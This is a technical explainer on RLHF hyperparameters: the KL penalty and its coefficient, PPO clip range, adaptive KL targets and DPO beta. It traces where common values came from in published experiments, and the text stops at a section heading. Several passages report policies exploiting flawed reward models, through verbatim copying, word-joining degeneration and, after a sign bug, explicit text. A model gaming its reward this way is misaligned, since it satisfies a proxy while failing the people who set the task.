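# RLHF rules of thumb: where the thresholds came from and whether they hold at scale

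## The thresholds and what each one limits

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training a language model on people's judgements of its answers. It follows two earlier stages: pre-training on a large body of text, and supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual sequence. The supervised model writes two answers to one prompt and a human labeller picks the better one. The prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer make up a preference pair. A separate network, the reward model, then learns from many such pairs to give any answer a single score. A popular choice for this step is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a labeller prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ depends only on the gap between their scores:

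$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $r$ is the score, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give even odds, and a score gap of 2.2 gives odds of about nine to one.

The language model now becomes the policy, which gives a probability distribution over responses for each prompt. The policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. But the reward model gives sensible scores only for text fairly close to its training data. In *Regularization*, a chapter of an online book on RLHF, Lambert lists the results of too much optimisation: repeated text, switches of language, strings of special characters, and mathematical reasoning that a reader can follow but that reaches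 a badly wrong answer. Practitioners therefore keep a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, usually the supervised model, as the reference policy and penalise the policy for moving away from it.

### The KL penalty

The standard objective is the average score minus a charge for drift:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D,\, y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

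$D$ is the set of training prompts, $\pi_\theta$ the policy with weights $\theta$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference policy, and $\lambda$ the KL coefficient. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations still used the KL penalty as of 2026.

KL divergence (Kullback–Leibler divergence, in full) measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{y} P(y)\,\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

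The divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with the natural logarithm. Suppose a prompt allows only two responses, "yes" and "no". The reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5, and after some training the policy gives "yes" 0.9 and "no" 0.1. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), which is 0.529 − 0.161, or 0.368 nats. Two identical distributions give zero. The order matters, since swapping the two distributions gives 0.511 nats. RLHF puts the policy first, so the penalty is heaviest on responses that have become common under the policy but are rare under the reference.

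In this example, drift can never exceed ln 2, about 0.69 nats, even if the policy always answers "yes". A drift of 6 nats makes sense only for a response of many tokens (the word fragments a model generates one at a time), because the logarithms add up over the tokens. A mean log-ratio of 6 nats means that a typical response is about 400 times as probable under the policy as under the reference.

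Summing over every possible response is infeasible, so software estimates the divergence by sampling responses from the policy and subtracting each one's log-probability under the reference model from its log-probability under the policy. In the toy case, a sampled "yes" gives +0.59 and a sampled "no" gives −1.61. The average over many samples approaches 0.368, so a negative value for a single response is not a sign of a bug.

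The KL coefficient is a price per nat and not a limit on nats. The objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues take from earlier work:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\lambda\big)$$

$Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. If "yes" earns a reward of 1 and "no" earns 0, a coefficient of 0.455 gives an optimal policy that answers "yes" with probability 0.9 and "no" with probability 0.1. Lowering the coefficient to 0.1 pushes "yes" above 99.99 per cent and drift close to its maximum. If the reward for "yes" were only 0.1, the same coefficient of 0.1 would leave "yes" at 73 per cent and drift at 0.11 nats. The drift a coefficient allows therefore depends on the scale of the rewards.

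### The clip range and the clip fraction

The KL penalty concerns the distance from a fixed starting point. The clip range concerns the size of each update along the way. It belongs to proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm that Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced for simulated robots and video games. PPO works in rounds. The current policy generates a batch of responses, the optimiser takes several gradient steps on that batch, and a new round starts with fresh responses. The version that generated the batch is the sampling policy, $\pi_{\text{old}}$. PPO maximises

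$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\tilde{\rho}_t A_t\big], \qquad \tilde{\rho}_t = \begin{cases} \min(\rho_t,\, 1+\varepsilon) & \text{if } A_t \ge 0 \\ \max(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon) & \text{if } A_t < 0 \end{cases}, \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

An implementation flips the sign of the objective to get a loss. For a language model, $a_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $s_t$ is the prompt plus everything generated before that token. The advantage $A_t$ estimates how much better the token was than the average alternative. The ratio $\rho_t$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when it was sampled. The clipped ratio $\tilde{\rho}_t$ can't rise above $1+\varepsilon$ when the advantage is positive or fall below $1-\varepsilon$ when it is negative.

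If a token had probability 0.10 at sampling time and $\varepsilon$ = 0.2, a positive advantage means that raising the probability improves the objective only up to 0.12. With a negative advantage, lowering the probability improves the objective only down to 0.08. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning*, another chapter of the same book, covers the remaining cases. When the ratio has left the range in the wrong direction, for example because a token with a positive advantage has become less probable, the objective uses the unclipped ratio and the gradient still pushes the ratio back.

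Clipping removes the incentive to push the ratio between the new and old policies' token probabilities outside a set range, but it doesn't prevent the ratio from leaving that range. Roitman (2026) overstates the limit in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* by writing that the policy changes by at most 20 per cent per update step. At the first gradient step on a batch, every ratio equals 1, so only the learning rate limits the size of that step. Because all tokens share the same weights, a step that helps one token can also move another's ratio well outside the range. OpenAI's teaching page *Proximal Policy Optimization* warns that the new policy can still end up too far from the old one. A comment in *Source code for stable_baselines3.ppo.ppo*, part of the widely used reinforcement learning library Stable-Baselines3, says the library offers a separate limit because clipping is not enough.

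The clip fraction is the share of tokens in a batch whose ratio lies outside the clip range. It is used for monitoring and is not part of any loss. It overstates how many tokens have stopped contributing, because tokens whose ratio moved in the wrong direction still have a gradient. It also depends on the number of gradient steps per batch. Lambert puts common practice at one to four, and a team that takes only one will see a clip fraction of zero at any clip range, unless its generation and training software compute different probabilities for the same tokens.

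### Two quantities named "target KL"

One "target KL" refers to drift from the reference policy over the whole run. It is usually used in an adaptive controller, which PyTorch's *AdaptiveKLController* credits to early preference-tuning experiments by Ziegler and colleagues. The controller lowers the KL coefficient when measured drift is below the target, which lets the policy move further, and raises it when drift is above. Typical targets are several nats per response. Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, the documentation for version 0.11.4 of the TRL training library, lists a default target of 6.0 and a starting coefficient of 0.2. The controller steers drift towards the target but does not cap it, so a KL budget that is supposed to end a run needs its own stopping rule.

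The other "target KL" refers to drift from the sampling policy within one update and is typically about 0.01. Schulman and colleagues tested targets of 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 as an alternative to clipping. Their rule doubles a penalty weight when the measured divergence is more than 1.5 times the target and halves it when the divergence is below the target divided by 1.5. OpenAI's code keeps clipping and uses the target for early stopping, ending gradient steps on a batch once the mean divergence passes a threshold.

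Part of the 600-fold gap between 6 and 0.01 comes from the units. Schulman and colleagues average the divergence over time steps, which are tokens for a language model, while the whole-run figure sums it over a response. A mean of 0.01 nats per token comes to 3 nats over a 300-token response. Schulman and colleagues also put the sampling policy first in the divergence, the reverse of the RLHF order.

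A tight limit on each update does not cap the total drift from the reference policy, because the sampling policy is updated every round while the reference stays fixed. In the yes-or-no example, suppose each of three updates raises the probability of "yes" by 20 per cent, the most that a clip range of 0.2 leaves unpenalised. The probability goes from 0.5 to 0.6, then 0.72, then 0.864. The first update moves the policy 0.02 nats from the sampling policy, but after the third it is 0.30 nats from the reference.

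The per-update limit and the whole-run target for drift from the reference policy are easy to confuse because training libraries name them inconsistently. In OpenAI's code and Stable-Baselines3, `target_kl` is the per-update limit, though Stable-Baselines3 sets none by default. *Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO)*, a page in the documentation for the verl library, uses the same name for a setting of the controller for drift from the reference policy. PyTorch calls the per-update target `dtarg` and sets it to 0.01. Hugging Face has both settings in one configuration. Its whole-run target is `target`, set to 6.0, while `target_kl`, set to 1.0, ends the optimisation loop early, but only if the user turns early stopping on.

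Sample code in Roitman passes `target_kl=6.0` to the Hugging Face library with the comment "Adaptive KL target". Under version 0.11.4, that line would change the early-stopping threshold and leave the adaptive target at its default. The default is also 6.0, so the mistake would be easy to miss. But someone who copied the line and changed the number to 4 would get a run that still targets a KL of 6.

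### Direct preference optimisation and the several betas

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does away with both the reward model and the sampling of new responses during training. Rafailov and colleagues start from the exact solution above and rearrange it, so that the reward becomes $\lambda$ times the log-ratio of the best policy to the reference, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, which uses only the gap between two rewards. What remains is a loss on preference pairs, with the constant now written $\beta$:

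$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y_w,\,y_l)}\Big[\ln \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,\ell(y_w) - \ell(y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad \ell(y) = \ln \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

The preferred answer is $y_w$, the rejected one is $y_l$, and $\ell(y)$ is the log-ratio of policy to reference for an answer $y$. In Roitman's worked example, the log-probability of $y_w$ rises from −16.1 under the reference to −15.3 under the policy, while that of $y_l$ falls from −12.5 to −12.8. This gives $\ell(y_w) = +0.8$ and $\ell(y_l) = -0.3$, a gap of 1.1 nats. A DPO beta of 0.1 scales the gap to 0.11, the logistic function of 0.11 is 0.527, and the loss is 0.64. The loss for this pair has barely fallen from 0.69, its value at the start of training, when policy and reference are identical.

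Raising that 0.527 to 0.9 requires a gap between the log-ratios of 22 nats at a beta of 0.1, but only 4.4 nats at a beta of 0.5. A larger DPO beta therefore lets the policy satisfy the loss with less movement, which keeps it closer to the reference. Roitman writes in one passage that a large beta makes the policy move aggressively, but a later selection table, consistent with the loss, labels 0.01 "very aggressive" and 0.5 "very conservative".

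The symbol $\beta$ refers to several different coefficients, so a configuration line such as `beta: 0.1` is ambiguous unless the reader knows which loss it belongs to. Rafailov and colleagues use $\beta$ for both the KL coefficient and the DPO constant because the two are the same number in the derivation. In training, however, the KL coefficient weights drift measured on freshly sampled responses against scores whose scale depends on the particular reward model. DPO's $\beta$ multiplies log-ratios on a fixed set of pairs, and DPO neither measures the divergence nor uses a reward model. Schulman and colleagues use $\beta$ for yet another weight, on divergence from the sampling policy, and tried values from 0.3 to 10.

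### The values in two guides of 2026

An inherited configuration may also limit how much longer answers can become, for instance as a multiple of the supervised model's average length. Neither the RLHF objective nor the DPO loss contains such a limit, so a team has to add it separately.

Two recent guides show which values are being recommended. Roitman's long textbook has a table of critical PPO settings. Verma's *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports on runs with small GPU budgets, mostly with verifiable rewards (scores from a checker such as a unit test). Its hyperparameter table has a column headed "Safe range / value".

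| Threshold | What it acts on | Roitman | Verma |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL coefficient | Price of drift from the reference policy | 0.01 to 0.1 (initial value) | At least 0.001 |
| Target KL, whole run | Drift from the reference policy | 4 to 8 | Not in the table; a maximum of about 0.5 elsewhere |
| Target KL, one update | Drift from the sampling policy | No entry | No entry |
| Clip range | Change in probability that still earns a gain within one update | 0.2 | 0.2 down and 0.28 up for GRPO; about 0.0003 for GSPO |
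| Clip fraction | Share of tokens outside the clip range | No entry | No entry |
| DPO beta | Scale of the log-ratios in the DPO loss | 0.01 to 0.5, with 0.1 as standard | No entry |
| Response length | Growth in the length of answers | No entry | No entry |

GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) is a variant of PPO that scores each response against others to the same prompt. GSPO (group sequence policy optimisation) replaces the token ratios with their geometric mean, giving one ratio for the whole response. This mean stays much closer to 1 than individual token ratios do, which is why GSPO's clip range is so small.

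In Verma, "safe" means safe from particular failures. Using GRPO's 0.2 with GSPO produced invalid numbers at the first step, and a KL coefficient below the floor is associated with reference drift, in which reward rises while evaluation scores fall. The maximum of 0.5 comes from a chapter on reading training dashboards, which describes its thresholds as starting points. The book treats a clip fraction close to 1, or answers that keep growing while accuracy stays flat, as warning signs.

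The whole-run KL figures also lack a clear unit. Verma gives no unit for the 0.5. In a worked example with responses of up to 512 tokens, Roitman describes typical drift as 3 to 8 averaged across tokens. Taken literally, that is at least 3 nats per token, or more than 1,500 nats for a full-length response. If the 3 to 8 is a total per response, as with the usual whole-run target, the mean at that length is below 0.02 nats per token. Anyone copying the number has to check the training code to see whether it sums KL over tokens or averages it.

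## Where the KL targets and penalty coefficients came from

Most of the KL settings in use resemble, or descend from, those of three OpenAI projects between 2019 and 2022. The adaptive controller comes from the earliest project, and the default target of 6 nats very probably does too. In that first project, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to continue text in a given style and to write summaries. They took the KL penalty from earlier work by Natasha Jaques and colleagues.

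### Targets of 6 and 10 nats for 24-token continuations

In the style tasks, the model read an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens from a book and wrote the next 24 tokens. Labellers saw four continuations and picked the happiest for the sentiment task or the most vividly descriptive for the descriptiveness task. A reward model learned from these choices, and PPO then trained the policy on two million generated continuations. Ziegler and colleagues targeted a KL divergence from the reference policy of 10 nats for sentiment and 6 nats for descriptiveness, or about 0.42 and 0.25 nats per token.

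They did this to solve a problem of measurement. Runs with the same KL coefficient but different random seeds sometimes ended with quite different amounts of drift, which made the trained models hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore let the coefficient vary, under a controller that compares measured drift with a target:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t\,(1 + K e_t), \qquad e_t = \max\!\Big(-0.2,\; \min\!\Big(0.2,\; \frac{m_t}{m_{\text{target}}} - 1\Big)\Big)$$

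Here $\lambda_t$ is the KL coefficient at update $t$, $m_t$ is the measured drift from the reference policy, and $m_{\text{target}}$ is the target. The relative error $e_t$ is limited to 0.2 in either direction, and $K$ is the gain, set to 0.1. With a target of 6 nats and a measured drift of 6.3, the error is 0.05 and the coefficient rises by half a per cent. If the measured drift is 9 nats, the controller clips the error from 0.5 to 0.2 and raises the coefficient by 2 per cent, the maximum for one update. At that rate, the coefficient doubles in 35 updates. Training on two million continuations in batches of 1,024 takes about 1,950 updates, so the coefficient had plenty of time to reach a suitable value.

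This procedure doesn't identify a safe amount of drift. Ziegler and colleagues give no reason for the targets of 6 and 10, and they report no human ratings of models trained to other targets. In the human evaluations, they varied how many comparisons the reward model was trained on, and whether labellers rated only the initial model's text or also the policy's text as training went on. They omitted error bars because they had no estimate of the variation between training runs, which they considered the largest source of uncertainty.

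They did vary drift in a side experiment, using a 124-million-parameter model and a sentiment classifier in place of human judgement. More drift brought higher reward but less natural text. For that model's learning curves, they chose yet another target, 8 nats, and ran five seeds.

In the style tasks, labellers judged style, and Ziegler and colleagues also relied on the KL penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic, so the KL target helped define the task. Most later work does not need the penalty for this, because labellers compare whole answers from an assistant and can mark down incoherent ones themselves.

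Ziegler and colleagues also used an unusual reference policy. They trained the model further on books, then divided its logits (the raw scores that are converted into token probabilities) by 0.7, which makes its text more predictable. If the original model gives one token ten times the probability of another, the modified model gives it about 27 times the probability. Moving probability onto the rarer token therefore adds more nats of KL divergence than it would with an unmodified reference, so a drift of 6 nats from this model is hard to equate with 6 nats from an ordinary one.

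### Fixed coefficients for summaries

For summarisation, Ziegler and colleagues dropped the KL target and fixed the penalty coefficient at 0.1 for news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and at 0.03 for TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts with summaries by the posters. The summaries were at most 75 tokens long. Because the team had scaled the reward to mean 0 and variance 1 on the initial model's output, the penalty for ten nats of drift from that model cancels one standard deviation of reward at a coefficient of 0.1. At 0.03, it takes 33 nats.

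The paper does not compare these coefficients with others either, and its results make both values hard to recommend. The best-trained policies copied whole sentences from the source 98 per cent of the time on news and 71 per cent on Reddit posts. Labellers still preferred this output to human-written reference summaries for 84 per cent of the news articles and 96 per cent of the Reddit posts. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that labellers had judged something other than the quality the researchers wanted, perhaps because copying is quick to check. A KL penalty cannot correct this mistake, because it only penalises drift from the original model and does not change what the reward model has learned to score.

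During a sentiment run in the same project, a code change accidentally flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. Labellers had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the policy learned to write it after any prompt, and nobody noticed until training had finished. Flipping only the reward would usually have made the output incoherent, but in this run the policy stayed close to natural language, and its output was fluent and, in the paper's words, "maximally bad".

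### How 6 nats became a library default

The TRL library brought the adaptive controller to many more users. Hugging Face turns it on by default, with a target of 6, a starting coefficient of 0.2, and a horizon of 10,000, which sets how fast the coefficient can move. Ziegler and colleagues used a fixed gain of 0.1 in their 2019 paper, while TRL divides the batch size by the horizon. For a batch of 1,024, the size used in the style tasks, this gives 0.102, almost exactly the 2019 value.

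The link from the paper to the default is inferred, because the TRL page gives no source for the 6. The page says the trainer was inspired by OpenAI's "learning to summarize" work, the later project described in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020). The main runs in that project used a fixed coefficient and no target. TRL's defaults match the older paper in the target, the implied gain, the four passes over each batch, and the learning rate of 0.0000141, an unusual figure also used in the 2019 style tasks. TRL's initial coefficient of 0.2 has no counterpart in the paper. The likeliest route into TRL is the code that Ziegler and colleagues released with their paper. Hugging Face's engineers certainly came to know that code well, since the company's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023) sets out to reproduce its results.

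If the inference is right, the default did not match the library's own example, since the default configuration names GPT-2 as the model and a classifier of film-review sentiment as the reward. Ziegler and colleagues used 6 nats for descriptiveness. For sentiment, they chose 10 with their large model and 8 with their small one.

The KL target has little influence in a short run because the coefficient changes slowly. With TRL's default batch size of 128, the gain is 0.0128 and the coefficient can change by at most about 0.25% per update. Over 100 updates it can rise from 0.2 to 0.26 or fall to 0.15, so a team using these defaults was in practice training with a nearly fixed coefficient of about 0.2.

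Hugging Face later rewrote its PPO trainer and removed the adaptive target, but Roitman's recommended range still includes 6. It does not include the 10 that Ziegler and colleagues used for sentiment.

### The coefficient of 0.05 in summarisation

Stiennon and colleagues returned to the Reddit posts with larger models and more careful labelling. They trained policies of 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters to write summaries of fewer than 48 tokens, and used a KL coefficient of 0.05 for both. They measured drift from a much better summariser than most of the 2019 summarisation runs did, because they had already fine-tuned their reference policy on Reddit summaries. The reference in most of the 2019 runs had never been trained on the task.

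They also scaled the reward differently, shifting the scores so that the human-written summaries averaged 0 without changing their spread. A one-point lead therefore still means winning about 73 per cent of comparisons, and at a coefficient of 0.05, the penalty for 20 nats of KL divergence cancels that lead.

The paper does not describe how the researchers chose a KL coefficient of 0.05. For the reward model, they tried at least seven learning rates and between three and ten seeds. For reinforcement learning, they set the learning rates from "small amounts of experimentation and rough model size extrapolation". They may have tuned reinforcement learning less because it took about 320 GPU-days on the 6.7-billion-parameter model. They varied the KL coefficient only in a separate study of overoptimisation, which used an earlier reward model.

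The shared value of 0.05 worked at both sizes. Labellers preferred the smaller policy's summaries to the human-written ones 61 per cent of the time, against 43 per cent for a supervised model ten times its size, and the larger policy did better still. These results are evidence that 0.05 was adequate for short Reddit summaries, but they don't show whether 0.02 or 0.1 would have done as well.

### InstructGPT's sweep against human ratings

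For InstructGPT, a set of instruction-following models built from GPT-3 with 1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters, OpenAI trained policies with different KL coefficients and had people rate their output from 1 to 7. The prompts came from users of OpenAI's interface and covered many kinds of task, most often open-ended writing, and responses could run to about 1,000 tokens. Ratings were poor for coefficients of 0 and 2 and best for those around 0.01 to 0.02. The final models of all three sizes used 0.02.

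The KL coefficient of 0.01 to 0.02 has the most direct support of any discussed here, because OpenAI tested a range of values and had people evaluate the results. But the policies in that sweep had another constraint besides the KL penalty. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI mixed in gradients from ordinary pre-training text, with a weight of 27.8, to stop the models losing skills such as reading comprehension. The optimum was therefore found with a recipe that few of the configurations inheriting the coefficient reproduce in full.

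A companion experiment on the 1.3-billion-parameter model tested whether the KL penalty could preserve those skills without pre-training text. Even a coefficient of 2, a hundred times the usual value, did not restore performance on two reading-comprehension benchmarks, and it sharply reduced the reward. Adding pre-training text with a weight of at least 20 restored performance on both benchmarks. Raising the KL coefficient is therefore unlikely to fix lost abilities.

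OpenAI does not give the size of the model in the human-rating sweep, so the result cannot show whether the best coefficient changes with model size. The use of 0.02 at all three sizes is easier to explain because a single 6-billion-parameter reward model scored every policy. One point of reward therefore meant the same thing at each size, which removes one of the main reasons to adjust the coefficient.

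### From 0.05 down to 0.001

Later work widened the range much further. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023) studied PPO on a 7-billion-parameter chat model, mostly with Chinese prompts. Under plain PPO, the policy found fixed patterns that earned high reward. Its answers grew longer and more uniform, and both people and GPT-4 judged them worse. A KL penalty weight of 0.05 prevented this collapse and allowed longer training. Zheng and colleagues considered the penalty critical to stability.

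They also compared several weights. Each looser penalty gave higher reward and more drift, but the comparison did not include human ratings at each weight. They stopped many of these runs before the policy had reached its best performance, and they say they did not investigate the effect of model size. The experiment therefore gives much stronger support for having a penalty than for setting its weight to 0.05.

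Zheng and colleagues contrast their result with that of Anthropic, which used a weight of 0.001 and found that the penalty had no significant effect. That is unsurprising, because at that weight a drift of 100 nats lowers the reward by only 0.1 points, so the penalty would barely affect the policy for most of a run. The two results may therefore differ because Anthropic's penalty was too weak to matter. However, Zheng and colleagues also normalised and clipped their rewards in their final recipe, which changes the effect of any given weight.

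The later verl library also has a default coefficient of 0.001. This matches Anthropic's value, but the match doesn't show that one came from the other. Verl's default is a fiftieth of the 0.05 in the summarisation work and a two-hundredth of TRL's old starting value, so moving a configuration to verl and leaving the coefficient unset can reduce a substantial penalty to almost none. Roitman's recommended range excludes verl's default, while Verma's barely includes it.

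### One value at three model sizes

*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) provides the clearest test of whether a fixed coefficient carries over to other models. Huang and colleagues reproduced the Reddit summarisation work with Pythia, an openly available family of language models. They kept the coefficient at 0.05 and trained policies of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, with four seeds each. They also used the same learning rate for all three sizes, whereas Stiennon and colleagues had adjusted it for size.

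Results improved with model size. GPT-3.5, acting as judge, preferred summaries from the best 6.9-billion-parameter policy to human-written ones nearly 80 per cent of the time. The same coefficient still worked after a change of model family, tokenizer and learning rate, and across a nearly sevenfold range of model sizes.

A KL coefficient of 0.05 did not work reliably at the smallest size. Two of the 1-billion-parameter runs drifted by about 50 and 85 nats, and the judge preferred their summaries less than 20 per cent of the time. The policies had learned to run words together into long strings without spaces. These runs looked successful by the training objective, because the reward model overrated their summaries so much that their reward was higher even after subtracting the KL penalty.

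The spread of the rewards helps explain why the coefficient of 0.05 carried over as well as it did. Huang and colleagues report the standard deviation of each reward model's scores on a common validation set: 1.66 at 1 billion parameters, 1.36 at 2.8 billion and 1.91 at 6.9 billion. Dividing 0.05 by these figures gives a penalty per nat of 0.030, 0.037 and 0.026 standard deviations, so the effective penalty differed by a factor of only 1.4 across the sizes. These values are close to the 0.03 that Ziegler and colleagues used on Reddit posts with normalised rewards, though the two groups measured the spread on different samples, so the match is rough.

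The size of the effective penalty alone can't explain the failures, since the penalty at 1 billion parameters lies between those of the two larger models. The quality of the reward model is a more plausible cause. The smallest reward model agreed with GPT-3.5's preferences only about 40 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance, compared with 73 and 77 per cent for the larger ones. But two of the four runs at that size avoided the extreme drift, so the random seed mattered too. Ziegler and colleagues built their controller because of this kind of difference between seeds.

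Huang and colleagues kept the KL coefficient at 0.05 in all twelve runs. Their results support reusing that value for short Reddit summaries with a reasonably accurate reward model, but suggest caution with a weak one. They don't show that 0.05 is the best value at any model size, or that it would work for long answers, dialogue or code.

Across the published experiments, nearly every condition that gives a target or a coefficient its meaning changed from one project to the next:

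| Experiment | Value | Model | Response length (tokens) | Reward scaling | Runs | What varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, descriptiveness | Target of 6 nats | GPT-2, 774M | 24 | Mean 0, variance 1 | No repeats reported | Amount and timing of human labels |
| Ziegler and colleagues, sentiment | Target of 10 nats | GPT-2, 774M | 24 | Mean 0, variance 1 | No repeats reported | Amount and timing of human labels |
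| Ziegler and colleagues, simulated sentiment labels | Target of 8 nats | GPT-2, 124M | 24 | Classifier log-odds, or a normalised reward model | 5 seeds | Number of simulated labels |
| Ziegler and colleagues, news summaries | Coefficient of 0.1 | GPT-2, 774M | Up to 75 | Mean 0, variance 1 | No repeats reported | Amount and timing of human labels |
| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit summaries | Coefficient of 0.03 | GPT-2, 774M | Up to 75 | Mean 0, variance 1 | No repeats reported | Amount and timing of human labels |
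| Stiennon and colleagues | Coefficient of 0.05 | GPT-3 style, 1.3B and 6.7B | Under 48 | Human-written summaries average 0 | One main run per size | Model size |
| InstructGPT | Coefficient of 0.02 | GPT-3, 1.3B, 6B and 175B | Up to about 1,000 | Human demonstrations average 0 | Not given for the sweep | Coefficient, from 0 to 2, against human ratings |
| Zheng and colleagues | Coefficient of 0.05 | LLaMA-based, 7B | Up to 2,048 in evaluation | Normalised and clipped in the final recipe | Not given | Coefficient, against reward and drift |
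| Huang and colleagues | Coefficient of 0.05 | Pythia, 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B | Up to 53 | Human-written summaries average 0 | 4 seeds per size | Model size |

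## Converting a threshold to another tokenizer, response length or reward scale

A KL setting depends on the response length, tokenizer, reward scale and KL estimator of the experiment it came from, and configurations rarely include any of these. Arithmetic can correct for most of the differences between that experiment and a new one, but even an equivalent setting may be a poor choice for the new task.

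### KL per response and KL per token

A language model gives a response the product of its token probabilities. The log-ratio of policy to reference for a whole response is therefore a sum over its $T$ tokens:

$$\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\ln \pi_\theta(y_t \mid s_t) - \ln \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid s_t)\big]$$

As before, $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens before position $t$. Averaging the left side over responses sampled from the policy gives the KL per response. On the right, averaging over the next token while holding the earlier ones fixed turns each term into the KL divergence between two next-token distributions. The result is the chain rule, which Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, use as their starting point for sequences:

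$$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{response}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s_t)\big)\Big]$$

A target of 6 nats over the 24 tokens of the 2019 style tasks is 0.25 nats per token. Over a 500-token answer, the same 6 nats is 0.012 nats per token. Keeping 0.25 nats per token would allow 125 nats per response. A typical response would then be about $10^{54}$ times as probable under the policy as under the reference, compared with about 400 times at 6 nats.

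Whether to keep the per-response or the per-token figure depends on where in the answer training changes the model's output. If training changes only the opening, the total KL stays near 6 nats however long the answer runs, so the per-response figure is the natural one to carry over. If it changes the wording of every sentence a little, the total grows with length and the per-token figure is more stable. Plotting KL by token position on a short trial run shows which case applies.

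"Mean KL per token" on a dashboard could be either of two averages, which can differ when response lengths vary. Suppose one response has 100 tokens and a drift of 10 nats, and another has 900 tokens and a drift of 18 nats. Averaging the two per-token figures (0.1 and 0.02) gives 0.06 nats, but dividing the total of 28 nats by the total of 1,000 tokens gives 0.028.

The KL coefficient has the same problem. Lambert's sample code sums the token log-probabilities before subtracting, so with a coefficient of 0.05, a drift of 10 nats over 200 tokens lowers the reward by 0.5 points. Code that averages over tokens would subtract only 0.0025, and the coefficient would have to rise to 10 to match. No single conversion factor works for mixed lengths, because averaging penalizes a nat in a 1,000-token response one-tenth as much as a nat in a 100-token one.

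### A target of 0.1 in RL4LMs and a target of 6 in TRL

Most of the apparent disagreement between two libraries comes from their units. TRL's old default target was 6 nats. RL4LMs, another library for training language models with reinforcement learning, was tested with targets from 0.02 to 0.1. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022), which introduced RL4LMs, defines the library's controller using the divergence at a single token.

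They tested the targets by training a 117-million-parameter GPT-2 to continue film reviews positively. The policy generated 48 tokens from a prompt of up to 64, and a sentiment classifier supplied the reward. The table gives their PPO results over five seeds, with each target converted to nats per response. Lower perplexity means that a language model assigns the text higher probability, which indicates more natural writing.

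| Target per token | Over 48 tokens | Sentiment score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 0.489 | 32.2 |
| 0.02 nats | 0.96 nats | 0.546 ± 0.022 | 33.1 ± 0.1 |
| 0.05 nats | 2.4 nats | 0.594 ± 0.022 | 33.8 ± 0.4 |
| 0.1 nats | 4.8 nats | 0.602 ± 0.012 | 33.8 ± 0.2 |
| No KL limit | – | 0.838 ± 0.061 | 41.9 ± 1.8 |

After conversion, the largest RL4LMs target is close to TRL's 6, but copying the raw numbers between the libraries would make the target far too high or far too low. Entering 6 in RL4LMs would set a target of 288 nats over 48 tokens, and the controller would keep lowering the coefficient because the run might never drift that far. Entering 0.1 in TRL would set a target of 0.002 nats per token over the same length, and the controller would keep raising the coefficient.

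Sifa and colleagues conclude that a target of 0.1 reduces fluency too much and that 0.02 or 0.05 is needed. Their final scores give little support for preferring 0.05 to 0.1, since the two differ by less than the spread between seeds on both measures. But training without a limit clearly did damage, as the policy wrote stock praise whatever the review was about. Fluency broke down somewhere between 4.8 nats and no limit, and they tested nothing in that range.

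They also don't report how much drift each run reached, and the controller may not have had enough updates to reach its targets. The settings imply 50 policy updates. The controller code in RL4LMs changes the coefficient by at most 2 per cent per step, so with one step per update the coefficient could rise from 0.1 to at most 0.27. The paper gives a limit of 4 per cent per step, which would allow a rise to 0.71.

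The two units are just as easy to confuse in the newer verl library, because the names of its controller settings don't mention one.

### What a change of tokenizer alters

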